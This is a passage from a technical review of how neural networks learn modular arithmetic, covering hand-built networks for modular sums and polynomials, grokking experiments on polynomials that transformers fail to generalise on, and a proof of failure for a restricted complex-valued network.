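The advantage of the auxiliary modulus over extra zeros depends partly on the training setup. Kikuchi and colleagues tested 16 variants of their transformer on eight terms modulo 97, with each number as a separate symbol. Accuracy ranged from 0.9% to 98.5% with extra zeros and from 14.2% to 92.5% with the auxiliary modulus. Extra zeros did best in two variants that used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Accuracy in those variants was 97.2% and 98.5% with extra zeros, compared with 17.5% and 14.2% with the auxiliary modulus. The main comparison used no dropout. On a harder task, 64 terms modulo 433,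 accuracy varied from 34.0% to 78.4% depending on the choice of K and r within the recommended range.

It is also unclear why either method works. Kikuchi and colleagues argue that both help by reducing how often the sum wraps around the modulus. But Saxena and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the zeros with another fixed number. For p = 42,899 they used 24,606, which is more than half the modulus, so the padded sums wrapped around slightly more often than random ones. The smaller number of varying terms therefore explains the benefit of extra zeros better than reduced wrapping does. The auxiliary modulus does not reduce the number of varying terms, so it may help for a different reason.

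Both papers report training results, but neither gives a closed-form solution or explains what the trained weights compute. Adding 128 terms in a tree of pairs would take seven layers, and these transformers have four. They might combine more than two numbers per layer, or add all the numbers in one attention step and then approximate a periodic function of the total, much as a sine unit does.

### Width, depth and training compared

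| Network | Width | Depth | Does training find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, squared units | 6 · floor(p/2) for any S | S − 1 steps | One experiment on a related task found matching structure |
| Tree, squared units | 3S · floor(p/2) in the widest layer | log₂ S hidden layers | Untested for modular sums; some transformers show similar patterns on permutations |
| Sine units with biases | 2 for any S | 1 hidden layer | Wide sine networks learn the task; nobody has shown that they find this formula |
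| Transformers trained on long sums | 256 numbers per position, 2,048 feed-forward units | 4 layers | Training reaches high accuracy, but there is no formula to compare it with |

The sine network is by far the smallest, but its periodicity is built into the activation. The squared networks have to build their waves from the weights, which requires width proportional to p to do exactly. However, they use only squaring and adding, and their two-number building block can be combined with the multiplication network described earlier.

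## Arbitrary polynomials assembled from multiplication and addition networks

The polynomial 2n⁴m + n²m² + 3nm³ mixes multiplication and addition. Discrete logarithms turn each of its products into a sum, but they do not help with the additions between the terms, because the log of a sum has no simple relation to the logs of its parts. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* therefore uses separate networks for the two operations and connects them. The construction is meant for any polynomial in two variables,

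c₁·n^(a₁)·m^(b₁) + c₂·n^(a₂)·m^(b₂) + … + c_S·n^(a_S)·m^(b_S) modulo p

where S is now the number of terms in the polynomial. Without its coefficient, each term is a product of powers, or monomial. The network has three stages:

1. S multiplication networks work side by side. Each receives n and m as one-hot vectors and computes one monomial.
2. A softmax function turns the output of each multiplication network into a nearly one-hot vector.
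3. An addition network with S inputs multiplies the monomials by their coefficients and adds them up.

The first and last stages use the closed-form weights from the earlier sections, with the exponents built into the multiplication networks and the coefficients into the addition network. Only the softmax is new. It replaces each value tᵢ in a list with

exp(β·tᵢ) / Σ exp(β·tⱼ)

so that the new values are positive and add up to 1. The number β is the inverse temperature. The larger it is, the more of the total goes to the largest value. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* sets β to about 100.

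### One input pair, step by step

Let p = 23, n = 2 and m = 3. 5 is a primitive root modulo 23. To base 5, the log of 2 is 2 and the log of 3 is 16. These logs are defined modulo 22.

| Stage | n⁴m | n²m² | nm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logs | 4·2 + 16 = 24 | 2·2 + 2·16 = 36 | 2 + 3·16 = 50 |
| Modulo 22 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Number with that log | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| Coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Term modulo 23 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

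The first network therefore has its spike at output 2, the second at 13 and the third at 8. With 500 hidden units per network, the spike is close to 1 and the noise at the other outputs is typically about 0.09. The highest of the 22 wrong outputs will be around 0.2, or 0.8 below the spike. With β = 100, the softmax turns that difference into a ratio of e⁸⁰, which is more than 10³⁴. The three vectors that reach the addition network are therefore one-hot for practical purposes.

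The addition network has three inputs, so its hidden units compute cubes. A unit with frequency 1 and phases of 0 receives the cosines of 4, 13 and 1 steps around a circle divided into 23 equal steps. Before scaling, these sum to 0.460 − 0.917 + 0.963 = 0.506, and the unit outputs the cube, 0.129. Across all 2,000 units, the useful waves add up to a peak at 4 + 13 + 1 = 18. Ordinary arithmetic gives 2·48 + 36 + 3·54 = 294, which also leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23.

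### Why the intermediate results need cleaning

The addition network is designed for input vectors that each pick out a single weight. If a multiplication network passed on its raw output, each of the p − 1 wrong outputs would also add a small multiple of its own weight. For p = 97, these contributions typically add up to about 0.6 per monomial in a hidden unit's input, nearly as much as the cosine it should receive, which has a typical size of 0.7.

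Cubing then amplifies the error. By a rough estimate, the noise at the final outputs would rise from 0.11 to about 0.4 for p = 97. The spike has a height of 1 and must exceed all 96 wrong outputs, so many answers would be wrong. For p = 23, the noise would be about 0.24, and errors would be much rarer.

The softmax also has to be sharp. With β = 1, even without noise, a spike of 1 among 23 outputs would receive only 11% of the total. A wider multiplication network could in principle replace the softmax, but its noise falls only as 1/√N, whereas the softmax removes nearly all of the noise in one step.

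### Inputs of zero

If n or m is 0, all three monomials in the example are 0. The special unit in each multiplication network makes the output for 0 by far the largest, and the softmax turns this into the one-hot vector for 0. The addition network then computes 0 + 0 + 0.

The network would fail on almost all pairs with exactly one zero if it used the misprinted scale factor for multiplication. The reported accuracy is 100% over all pairs, so the tested networks almost certainly used the correct factor.

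The formula for nᵃmᵇ assumes that neither exponent is 0, so terms with only one variable need different treatment. For n³, for example, the special unit would output 0 whenever m = 0, although n³ does not depend on m. The simplest remedy is to skip the multiplication network for such terms and feed n directly into the addition network, whose weights can relabel it as n³. The polynomial n³ + nm² + m, which the transformers of Power and colleagues did not learn, then needs only one multiplication network, for nm².

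### Accuracy and losses

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* tested three polynomials at two moduli, six tasks in all, with 500 hidden units in each multiplication network and 2,000 in the addition network. The loss is the average squared difference between the outputs and the one-hot vector for the correct answer, over all p² input pairs:

| Polynomial | Loss, p = 97 | Loss, p = 23 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
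| 2n⁴m + n²m² + 3nm³ | 0.007674 | 0.009758 | 100% |
| n⁵m³ + 4n²m + 5n²m³ | 0.007660 | 0.009757 | 100% |
| 7n⁴m⁴ + 2n³m² + 4n²m⁵ | 0.007683 | 0.010201 | 100% |

For p = 97, these losses are surprisingly close to 1/97, or 0.0103, the loss of a network whose outputs are all 0. The losses are this high because they include small errors at all 96 wrong outputs, whereas accuracy depends only on which output is largest. With noise of 0.11, the gap between the spike and a wrong output is about six times its random variation, so a wrong answer anywhere in the table is very unlikely.

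The losses hardly depend on the polynomial, as expected if the softmax removes the multiplication networks' noise and leaves only the addition network's noise. However, the losses are lower than the formula predicts. With a spike of height 1, the noise alone should give a loss of about 0.0127 at both moduli.

A different scale for the addition network's weights would explain this. If each weight were multiplied by (1/N)^(1/4) instead of (4/(3N))^(1/4), the spike would have a height of ¾ and the noise would shrink by the same factor. The expected losses would then be about 0.0078 for p = 97 and 0.0098 for p = 23, close to the reported figures, and the accuracy would not change.

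### Size compared with a lookup table

The assembled network has 3 × 500 + 2,000 = 3,500 hidden units. A lookup table with one unit per input pair needs 9,409 for p = 97 but only 529 for p = 23, so at the smaller modulus the table is the smaller network. Counting weights instead of units gives the same ranking:

| | p = 97 | p = 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units, lookup table | 9,409 | 529 |
| Hidden units, assembled network | 3,500 | 3,500 |
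| Weights, lookup table | 2,738,019 | 36,501 |
| Weights, assembled network | 1,212,500 | 287,500 |

The noise in the assembled network does not depend on p, while the table grows with p². At these widths, the assembled network has fewer hidden units than the table for every prime from 61 up.

Random phases account for much of its size. With the exact weights of Marchetti and colleagues, a multiplication network for p = 97 would need 289 hidden units, including the one for zeros, and a three-term addition network would need 768. Three multiplication networks and one addition network would need 1,635 in total. For p = 23 the total would be 377, fewer than the table's 529.

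Each additional monomial requires another multiplication network, but the addition network is the more serious constraint because its width grows exponentially with the number of terms. The addition network would need about 13,000 random-phase units to keep the noise at 0.11 with a fourth monomial, already more than the whole lookup table for p = 97. Adding the monomials one at a time with a recurrent network avoids this growth.

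Modulo a prime p, every two-input table is a polynomial, even one filled in at random. There are p² possible monomials with exponents from 0 to p − 1, and each of the p^(p²) ways to choose their coefficients gives a different table. A random table for p = 97 corresponds to a polynomial with about 9,300 terms, roughly one for every entry. The method can therefore represent any polynomial if the network is wide enough, but however the terms are added, it saves units only when the polynomial has few terms.

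### Representing a polynomial and learning it

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* describes all six tasks as impossible to learn by training standard networks, though the training failures in its appendix are for other polynomials. The construction proves that such failures need not mean the network is unable to represent the polynomial. A lookup table also proves this, but the assembled network is a stronger example because it computes every answer from a rule.

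More generally, a network can represent any calculation that a digital circuit can perform, often at modest size. For example, *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) constructs ReLU networks that add and multiply binary numbers modulo a power of two. The width and depth of the addition networks grow in proportion to the number of bits.

The proof does not carry over to every trained network. The assembled network has two hidden layers with a softmax between them, whereas the networks in the training experiments had a single hidden layer of 5,000 squared units. A single layer of squared units can store any table if it is wide enough, because two units can form a product of two weights that picks out one input pair. At two units per input pair, this takes 18,818 units for p = 97, and the assembled network does not show whether 5,000 would be enough.

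The construction also leaves out the hardest part of the learning problem, which is finding the number of monomials and their exponents and coefficients. Whoever sets the weights must already know these, but a trained network has to learn them from examples that give only the polynomial's value, not the values of individual monomials.

The examples contain enough information to identify the polynomial. For p = 97, there are about 10¹⁷ polynomials with three terms whose exponents lie between 1 and 96. Nine answers modulo 97 can take about 8 × 10¹⁷ combinations of values, so in principle not many more than nine input pairs should identify the polynomial, and half of the table provides about 4,700 pairs. The difficulty is finding the polynomial, because a partly correct decomposition may give answers that look no better than random, which leaves training with little to improve on.

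### The proposal to train the parts as experts

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* calls its component networks experts and compares the assembled network to a mixture of experts. In the usual mixture of experts, as Smithline and Mascioli (2026) describe it in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, a router selects one or a few subnetworks for each input. The assembled network has no router, and every input passes through all the multiplication networks and then through the addition network.

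The paper suggests training the experts separately on multiplication and addition tables, then combining them. It also suggests that mixture-of-experts models could learn arbitrary modular tasks, but leaves this to future work. Separately trained experts would probably work, since squared networks learn both products and many-term sums, and the softmax would clean up their outputs just as well. But whoever connects them would still have to specify the polynomial. Training a mixture of experts on the polynomial's own table is a much harder problem, because the model would have to find the decomposition itself.

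No published work appears to have done either for polynomials modulo p. Doshi's dissertation, *Science of Deep Learning* (2025), includes the closed-form weights for sums and products but leaves the assembled network out of its section on general polynomials. The closest later work is *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), which chains an addition module and a multiplication module to compute a(a + b). The addition module produces seven values, which are rounded to 0 or 1 and passed to the multiplication module together with a. The rounding plays the same role as the softmax. The modules keep the weights they had when extracted, but their order is again fixed by hand.

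Smithline and Mascioli trained mixtures of experts on modular arithmetic, but only on addition modulo 113, with four experts in a one-layer transformer. Their results also give reason to doubt that a router would assign one operation to each expert. On another task, adding 7 to a three-digit number, they froze the router at its random starting weights. The transformer still solved the task, and the division of work between its attention and its experts was almost the same as with a trained router. Polynomials would also need experts in at least two successive layers, because the products must be computed before they can be added.

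Furuta and colleagues also went from elementary arithmetic to linear expressions, but they transferred layers and did not connect complete networks in sequence, so their results are a weaker guide.

Training can combine multiplication and addition without separate experts if the task is suitable. Doshi trained transformers on ax + by modulo 29, where the model has to infer a and b from worked examples in its input. A six-layer transformer trained on at least 256 of the 841 possible pairs (a, b) could also handle pairs that were not in its training data.

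Doshi's analysis suggests that a four-layer version finds a multiplier for each example input so that the multiplied inputs add up to the new input, then applies the same multipliers to the example answers. This takes both multiplication and addition. A two-layer version learned to multiply but was poor at adding, so it mostly rescaled a single example. Every training batch contained all the training pairs (a, b) equally often, because with ordinary random batches the models learned none of the tasks.

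For any fixed a and b, ax + by is a sum of relabelled inputs, so these transformers did not have to learn a table like the six above. Saxena and colleagues went further with sums of 16 numbers modulo 257. They raised each number to a power, squared the sum, and added another power of the first number, so the result was no longer separable. With their modified training data and loss, transformers learned such functions with good accuracy without anyone dividing the task into parts.

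## Polynomials that networks memorise but do not generalise on

A network built by hand can compute n³ + nm² + m, but no published training run has produced a network that generalises on this polynomial. Power and colleagues trained transformers on it modulo 97 for up to 100,000 steps, using as much as 95% of the data for training. The transformers fitted their training pairs but did not generalise to the rest. Power and colleagues write that the data are effectively random to such a model.

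Their twelve tasks included four polynomials that mix products with sums:

- n² + nm + m²
- n² + nm + m² + n
- n³ + nm
- n³ + nm² + m

Later studies have mostly reused these four, nearly always modulo 97, so the record of failures covers only a few polynomials.

Gromov trained the squared network on two such polynomials. On n³ + nm² + m, test accuracy stayed below 1% at a training fraction of 0.9, about the same as guessing. On n² + nm + m², it reached about 97% at a training fraction of 0.73, but perfect accuracy required a fraction above 0.95. The test loss also stayed well above the training loss, whereas for n + m the gap disappears. Gromov concluded that the network had not learned all the right features. Gromov sorts modular functions into those that networks learn easily, those that they learn only with a lot of data and time, and those that they never learn. According to Gromov, nobody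 knows how to predict which group a given function belongs to.

### Adding one term to a learnable polynomial

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposes a way to predict it. The paper took three polynomials of the separable form h(g₁(n) + g₂(m)), added one term to each, and trained networks with 5,000 squared hidden units on half of each table:

| Polynomial | Test accuracy, p = 97 | Test accuracy, p = 23 |
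|---|---|---|
| (4n + m²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4n + m²)³ + nm | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| (2n + 3m)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2n + 3m)⁴ − n² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5n³ + 2m⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5n³ + 2m⁴)² − m | 72.32% | 2.64% |

Training accuracy was 100% in all twelve runs. Guessing would give about 1% for p = 97 and 4% for p = 23.

The pairs show that high powers and mixed terms do not by themselves prevent learning. The polynomial (5n³ + 2m⁴)² expands to 25n⁶ + 20n³m⁴ + 4m⁸, which looks more complicated than n³ + nm, yet the network learned it perfectly. Subtracting the single term m was enough to stop the network from generalising.

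Repeated answers probably account for the 72.32% accuracy, which the paper does not explain. In (5n³ + 2m⁴)² − m, the input n matters only through its cube. Each nonzero cube modulo 97 has three cube roots, and for any given m these three values of n give the same answer. A network that gives them equal weights can answer an unseen pair by copying the answer of a training pair. When half of the table is used for training, at least one of the other two pairs is in the training set 75% of the time. Allowing for n = 0, which shares its cube with no other value, the predicted accuracy is 74.2%. Modulo 23, different numbers have different cubes, so the network has no answers to copy and its accuracy drops to chance. The network probably learned which inputs are interchangeable and memorised everything else.

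The answers of (2n + 3m)⁴ − n² also repeat, because reversing the signs of both n and m leaves the answer unchanged. This repetition helped the network much less. To use it, the network has to change both inputs together, which it cannot do by giving two numbers the same weights.

### How much data transformers needed

Furuta and colleagues varied the training fraction from 30% to 90%. Their one-layer transformers generalised on most separable tasks from 30% of the table. There were exceptions, such as n² − m, which took 40%, (n − m)³, which took 50%, and (n − m)⁴, which took 70%. But they learned every separable task from 70% or less, and none of the four mixed polynomials from less than 80%. The table gives the best test accuracy wherever they did not generalise:

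| Training fraction | n² + nm + m² | n² + nm + m² + n | n³ + nm | n³ + nm² + m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 47% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 56% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 60% | 65% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| 70% | 74% | 17% | 14% | 13% |
| 80% | generalised | 42% | 16% | 15% |
| 90% | generalised | 67% | generalised | 18% |

Accuracy on the first polynomial, n² + nm + m², rises steadily with more training data, mainly because swapping n and m leaves the polynomial unchanged. A transformer that memorises its training pairs and treats (n, m) and (m, n) alike gets about 30% of unseen pairs right when trained on 30% of all pairs, and about 70% when trained on 70%. The measured accuracies are only 4 to 7 percentage points higher.

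The second polynomial is the first one in disguise. Modulo 97,

n² + nm + m² + n = (n + 33)² + (n + 33)(m + 32) + (m + 32)² + 32

so the two tasks differ only in how the inputs and the result are labelled. For a network with separate weights for each input, such as Gromov's, they are equally hard. The shared embedding in the transformers of Furuta and colleagues makes a plain swap easy to learn, but not a swap combined with shifts of 33 and 32. At a training fraction of 70%, that difference separates 74% from 17%. Power and colleagues had also found that symmetric operations need less data than similar asymmetric ones, and they suspected that the architecture was partly responsible.

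Furuta and colleagues found that transformers trained on 90% of the table for n³ + nm generalised modulo 97 but not modulo 59 or 113. Repeated answers may again be the reason. Modulo 97, 35 and 61 are cube roots of 1, and their product is also 1. Replacing n by 35n and m by 61m therefore leaves n³ + nm unchanged, so almost every pair (n, m) belongs to a group of three with the same answer. With 90% of the table in the training set, a held-out pair has at least one of its two partners there 99% of the time. Modulo 59 and 113, the only cube root of 1 is 1, so there are no such groups. However, with 80% of the table, copying the answer from a partner would still give 96% accuracy, and the transformers reached only 16%. If the transformers did use these repeats, they learned to do so only when nearly the whole table was available.

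Even the 18% accuracy on n³ + nm² + m, well above the 1% from guessing, does not require knowing the rule. For any fixed nonzero n, one answer occurs once and every other answer occurs either twice or not at all. A transformer trained on 90% of the answers for that n can therefore narrow a missing entry to roughly ten candidates, the answers that have occurred only once so far.

Furuta and colleagues also checked whether the hard polynomials have more unevenly distributed answers than the easy ones, or training and test sets that differ more. They found no significant difference in either.

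### What the Fourier measures showed

To compare what the transformers had learned, Furuta and colleagues calculated two measures from the Fourier transform of the embedding. The Fourier frequency density is the share of cosine and sine components with more than half the strength of the strongest one. It is low when a few frequencies dominate. The Fourier coefficient ratio is the weaker of the cosine and sine components at each frequency divided by the stronger, averaged over all frequencies. It is low when the weights consist mainly of cosines or mainly of sines.

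During training on addition, the density fell and the ratio stayed high. The ratio fell on multiplication while the density stayed at 1, and both fell on nm + m. For n² + nm + m², the density did not change, the embedding had no clear pattern, and the outputs showed little beyond a constant component.

These measures are better evidence about whether a particular transformer generalised than about the polynomial itself. Furuta and colleagues take them as a sign that the polynomial is different in kind, but on nm + m the density also stayed flat when a transformer had too little data to generalise. The spectra for n² + nm + m² come from transformers trained on 30% of the table, which had mostly memorised it. They were also computed with the numbers in ordinary order, which completely hid the structure of multiplication. Spectra from the transformers that generalised from 80% of the table would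 be more informative, but Furuta and colleagues do not report them.

### The two hypotheses

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* states its prediction in two versions:

- **Weak generalisation:** A network with one hidden layer, trained on a polynomial in two variables modulo p with common optimisers, loss functions and regularisation methods, achieves 100% test accuracy if the polynomial has the form h(g₁(n) + g₂(m)) mod p, where g₁, g₂ and h are functions on the residues modulo p.
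- **Strong generalisation:** The same holds for any standard network, such as a deeper fully connected network or a transformer, trained without pre-training.

Under both hypotheses, networks learn separable polynomials but could learn others too. The paper nevertheless describes the hypotheses as a possible classification of polynomials into learnable and non-learnable, which also requires the converse, that networks fail on all non-separable polynomials. Only experiments support the converse, and the paper leaves a proof of either direction to future work.

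Even the stated direction is too strong if taken literally, because its only condition on the training fraction is a footnote saying that networks train on less than the whole table. Furuta and colleagues measured 3.1% on 2n + m at a training fraction of 30%, which would refute the literal version. A fairer reading is that for every separable polynomial, some training fraction below 100% is enough, and no result in these studies contradicts that.

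### Which tasks fit the form

The paper counts multiplication as separable, with discrete logarithms as g₁ and g₂ and powers of g as h. However, its formula uses arithmetic modulo p, while logs add modulo p−1. In the earlier example of 4 · 5 modulo 7, adding the logs modulo 7 rather than modulo 6 would give 2, when the correct product is 6.

No other labels would work on a clock with p hours either. For m = 1, all p products are different, so h must map each hour to a different answer. Since 0 · 1 = 0 · 2, m = 1 and m = 2 would then need the same label, which would make 1 · 1 equal to 1 · 2. The conflict comes from zero, and multiplication fits once zero is handled separately and the remaining p−1 numbers go on a clock with p−1 hours.

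With that allowance, some polynomials that appear to mix products and sums fit as well:

nm + m = (n + 1)m

nm + n + m = (n + 1)(m + 1) − 1

Each factor contains only one input, so a network can relabel n as the log of n + 1 and then multiply as before. In the second case, it also relabels the result. The same method works for any polynomial nm + an + bm + c, which equals (n + b)(m + a) + c − ab. Values that make a factor zero, such as n = 96 in (n + 1)m modulo 97, then need separate treatment.

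Training results are consistent with this. Furuta and colleagues' transformers learned nm + n + m from 30% of the table. They needed 50% for nm + m and nm − m, but 30% was enough when their inner layers were taken from a transformer trained on multiplication and kept frozen.

Failing to find labels for a polynomial does not prove that none exist, but for n² + nm + m² there is a short proof. No two values of n give the same answers for every m, so the p values of n need p different labels, which fill the clock. Changing m then only rotates the clock, so each answer must occur the same number of times whatever m is. But modulo 97, the only answer that occurs exactly once is 0 for m = 0 and 25 for m = 1. Treating zero separately does not help, because among nonzero n the answers that occur once are 1 and 25 for m = 1, but 3 and 4 for m = 2.

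The same test shows that n³ + nm² + m cannot be reduced to addition modulo p = 97. For m = 0, the answers are cubes, and every nonzero cube occurs three times. For m = 1, the answer 93 occurs exactly twice, at n = 15 and n = 41.

### A learned task outside the form

One task from Power and colleagues asks for x/y if y is odd and x − y if y is even. Their transformers generalised on it, which they took as evidence that generalisation does not require a task to have a clean interpretation in terms of a single group.

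This task is not separable on a clock with 97 hours, for the same reason that multiplication is not. With x = 0, y = 1 and y = 3 both give the answer 0, so these two values of y would need the same label, but with x = 1 they give 1 and 65. A clock with 96 hours is too small, because x − 2 takes 97 different values.

Dividing x by y when y is odd and subtracting y from x when y is even still needs only one hidden layer. In the exact solution for adding two numbers, each pair of squared units contributes a multiple of uv, which is 0 if v is 0. A network can therefore contain one set of units for subtraction, with v(y) = 0 for all odd y, and another for division, with v(y) = 0 for all even y, so that only one set contributes for any input. Modulo 97, each set has 288 units. Another pair of units, active only when x = 0 and y is odd, handles division of zero. The total is 578 units, far fewer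 than in a lookup table with one unit per input pair.

The converse of the hypotheses is therefore false if it covers all polynomials, because every table modulo a prime, including this one, is a polynomial. A weaker version might still be true, in which networks can learn a few separable tasks side by side if each input pair involves only one of them. In the four mixed polynomials, every pair involves both a product and a sum.

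Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning words in groups*, trained networks with one hidden layer on expressions such as aba, where a and b belong to a group in which the order of multiplication matters. Networks with 64 hidden units and squared activations, trained on 70% of the table for the 24 permutations of four objects, reached a median test accuracy of 98%. The hypotheses concern residues and so do not cover these tasks, but the results show that networks can generalise on tasks that a single modular addition cannot describe.

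### Factorising n² + nm + m²

Modulo 97, this polynomial is a product:

n² + nm + m² = (n − 35m)(n − 61m)

Multiplying out the right side gives n² − 96nm + 2,135m². Both −96 and 2,135 leave remainder 1 when divided by 97. For n = 2 and m = 3, the factors are −103 and −181, or 91 and 13 modulo 97. Their product, 1,183, leaves remainder 19, which equals 4 + 6 + 9.

The factors exist because 35 and 61 are cube roots of 1 modulo 97. For primes other than 3, the polynomial factorises this way only when p−1 is divisible by 3, so it factorises modulo 97 but not modulo 23, 59 or 113.

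Both of these factors contain both inputs, unlike the factors of (n + 1)m. A network cannot obtain n − 35m by relabelling n or m separately. It has to compute two sums, find the log of each, and add the logs. With the closed-form weights, that takes two layers, one for the sums and another for the product. A single hidden layer can still store the table if it is wide enough, so the factorisation does not prove that one layer is too few.

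Furuta and colleagues attribute networks' success on a polynomial to its being "factorizable", by which they mean that it is a power of n + m or n − m, or a sum of such powers. The separable form describes their results better. In the ordinary sense, n³ + nm = n(n² + m) factorises for every modulus, but it is still hard to generalise on because its second factor contains both inputs.

Gromov's 97% accuracy may also overstate how close networks come to learning n² + nm + m². The polynomial is unchanged when n and m swap places and when both change sign, so most pairs belong to a group of four with the same answer. At a training fraction of 0.73, a network that had memorised its training pairs and learned only these two symmetries would get 97.5% of unseen pairs right. At fractions above 0.95, it would get almost all of them right. Gromov's network may have done something else, since the similar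 network trained on (2n + 3m)⁴ − n² made little use of the same change of signs. But high accuracy on a randomly chosen test set cannot show whether a network has learned more than the symmetries. A stricter test would hold out each group of linked pairs as a whole.

### Later training results

Longer training has not helped networks generalise on these polynomials at a training fraction of one half. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers for up to 200,000 steps with three random seeds. The transformers reached 90% test accuracy on addition, subtraction, multiplication and n² + m² within about 1,900 to 3,400 steps, but no run exceeded 78% on n² + nm + m² or n³ + nm.

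Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, repeated all twelve tasks of Power and colleagues with five seeds each and up to 50,000 epochs (at least 450,000 steps). The transformers generalised on eight tasks, including the one that switches between division and subtraction, and failed on the four mixed polynomials. They also estimated how many directions each transformer used in the 128-dimensional space before the output layer. The estimates were below 30 for the transformers that generalised and between 30 and about 50 for those that failed. Training had compressed the representations in both groups, but less in the transformers that failed.

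Changing the training data has had more effect. Furuta and colleagues trained one transformer on n² + m², (n + m)² and n² + nm + m² together, with 30% of each table. The easier tasks helped it generalise on n² + nm + m², which it could not learn alone from that much data. They suggest that the three tasks need the same representations. Their answers are also directly related:

2(n² + nm + m²) = (n² + m²) + (n + m)²

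The two easier tasks thus provide the intermediate results missing from the polynomial's own table. In a similar attempt, training on (n + m)³ as well raised accuracy on n³ + nm and n³ + nm² + m, but the accuracy levelled off before perfect generalisation.

A different training procedure may also help. *NeuralGrok* (2025) uses a small extra network to transform the gradients during training, and a transformer trained this way learned ac + bd − e modulo 7. Standard training did not learn this function within a million steps. It did not memorise the training data either, so this failure differs from the one on the mixed polynomials. A simpler method of altering the gradients also succeeded but took more than four times as long. Saxena and colleagues had likewise trained transformers on non-separable functions of 16 numbers by changing the data and the loss.

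These successes show that networks can learn some non-separable polynomials. It is still unclear whether ordinary training on a single polynomial's table can achieve this from, say, half of the entries. No run in these studies has done so for any of the four mixed polynomials, but this failure has not been proved for standard networks. Kam and colleagues' proof covers only a restricted network, whose architecture fixes in advance which functions it can express.

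## A restricted network in which failure can be proved

Proving that a network must fail requires an exact description of every function it can compute. A failed training run is not enough, because a longer run or a different optimiser might still succeed. Kam and colleagues give an exact description for a restricted network and test that description in 585 training runs.

### A network with two input numbers

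Let ω = exp(2πi/p), the point one step around a unit circle divided into p equal steps. The network receives the residues n and m as the points ωⁿ and ωᵐ instead of as one-hot vectors. Each hidden unit multiplies the two points by complex weights s and t, adds the results and raises the sum to a fixed power d. The output is a single complex number,

y = Σ v · (s·ωⁿ + t·ωᵐ)ᵈ

where the sum runs over all N hidden units, each with its own s, t and v. If the correct answer is q, the output should be ω^q. The natural way to read off an answer is to take the residue whose point lies nearest to y.

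With d = 2, one hidden unit computes

(s·ωⁿ + t·ωᵐ)² = s²·ω^(2n) + 2st·ω^(n+m) + t²·ω^(2m)

Every hidden unit produces the same three waves, ω^(2n), ω^(n+m) and ω^(2m), and the units differ only in the coefficients. The output layer adds the units up, so the result is always some combination of these three waves, however many units there are.

For any other power, the binomial theorem gives d + 1 waves:

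ω^(ln + (d−l)m), for l = 0, 1, …, d

Each of these waves is a character of the pairs (n, m). There are p² such characters, and any function of n and m is a combination of them. For p = 97 and d = 6, the network can use 7 of the 9,409 characters. Kam and colleagues also prove the converse, that with at least d + 1 hidden units the network can produce every combination of its d + 1 waves.

Extra width doesn't help because the activation is a polynomial. Voigtlaender (2020) points out in *The universal approximation theorem for complex-valued neural networks* that a network with a polynomial activation and a given depth computes only polynomials up to a fixed degree, however wide it is. Gromov's squared network also has a polynomial activation, but it can store any table if it is wide enough, because its inputs are two one-hot vectors. Together these contain 2p numbers, whose products include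 a separate one for every pair (n, m). Kam and colleagues' network has only two input numbers to multiply.

### Which tasks the network can represent

For a task c₁n + c₂m, the target ω^(c₁n + c₂m) is itself a single character. Different characters are orthogonal: multiplying one by the complex conjugate of another and averaging over all pairs gives 0. No combination of other characters can therefore reproduce the target, even in part. The network can represent the task only if the target is one of its own d + 1 waves. For coefficients between 0 and p − 1, and d below p, this means

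c₁ + c₂ = d

Ordinary addition, n + m, therefore requires d = 2, and two hidden units are enough, since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. With d = 3, the network can produce waves only for 3n, 2n + m, n + 2m and 3m, so it cannot compute n + m. Adding a bias to each hidden unit would relax the condition to c₁ + c₂ ≤ d, because expanding the power would also produce lower-degree terms.

Subtraction is much harder for this network than addition. Modulo p, the coefficients of n − m are 1 and p − 1, so the network would need d = p, which means a 97th power for p = 97. Complex conjugation would solve the problem by reversing the angle of ωᵐ, but the network cannot conjugate numbers. Cosine weights avoid this problem because a cosine contains both ωⁿ and ω⁻ⁿ.

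Products and squares fail for another reason, which is that their targets contain too many waves:

- The target for nm contains all p² characters, each with strength 1/p.
- The target for n² + m contains p characters. It is a single wave in m, but n² spreads it over every frequency in n, each with strength 1/√p. The network has only one of these characters, the one for (d−1)n + m.
- The target for n² + m² spreads in both directions and again contains all p² characters.

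For p = 97 and d = 6, the network's waves account for 0.07% of the squared strength of the targets for nm and n² + m², and 1% for n² + m. No power d below p is enough for any of these tasks.

Kam and colleagues then prove that the network cannot memorise such a task either. Whatever the network's width, its lowest possible squared error on a large random training set is close to the share of the target that its waves cannot represent. With d = 6, the network has seven adjustable coefficients to fit about 3,760 training pairs. The proof leaves one step to an appendix that is missing from the paper, but the step is routine for a space with so few dimensions.

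The theorem limits only the error, and a network with a large error could still give correct answers. A short calculation rules out perfect accuracy on the full table. If every answer were correct, y would always point in almost the same direction as the target, so the average of y times the target's conjugate would be almost as large as the average size of y. But for a task such as 2n + m with d = 2, orthogonality makes the first average 0. For nm, n² + m and n² + m² with p = 97 and d up to 6, it is at most about a tenth of the average size of y.

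### The 585 training runs

Kam and colleagues trained networks with 128 hidden units on 39 tasks modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs. The tasks were the 35 sums c₁n + c₂m with c₁ + c₂ between 1 and 7, and nm, n² + m, n + m² and n² + m². They ran each task with every power d from 2 to 6 and three random seeds per power, for 585 runs in total.

The criterion predicted that 75 runs would succeed and 510 would fail, and 584 of the 585 predictions were correct. The exception was one run on n + 5m with d = 6, which succeeded after longer training with a limit on the size of the gradients. In the failed runs, even training accuracy stayed near 1%, the level expected from random guessing. In the successful runs, training and test accuracy rose together. No network memorised its training pairs without generalising, and none grokked.

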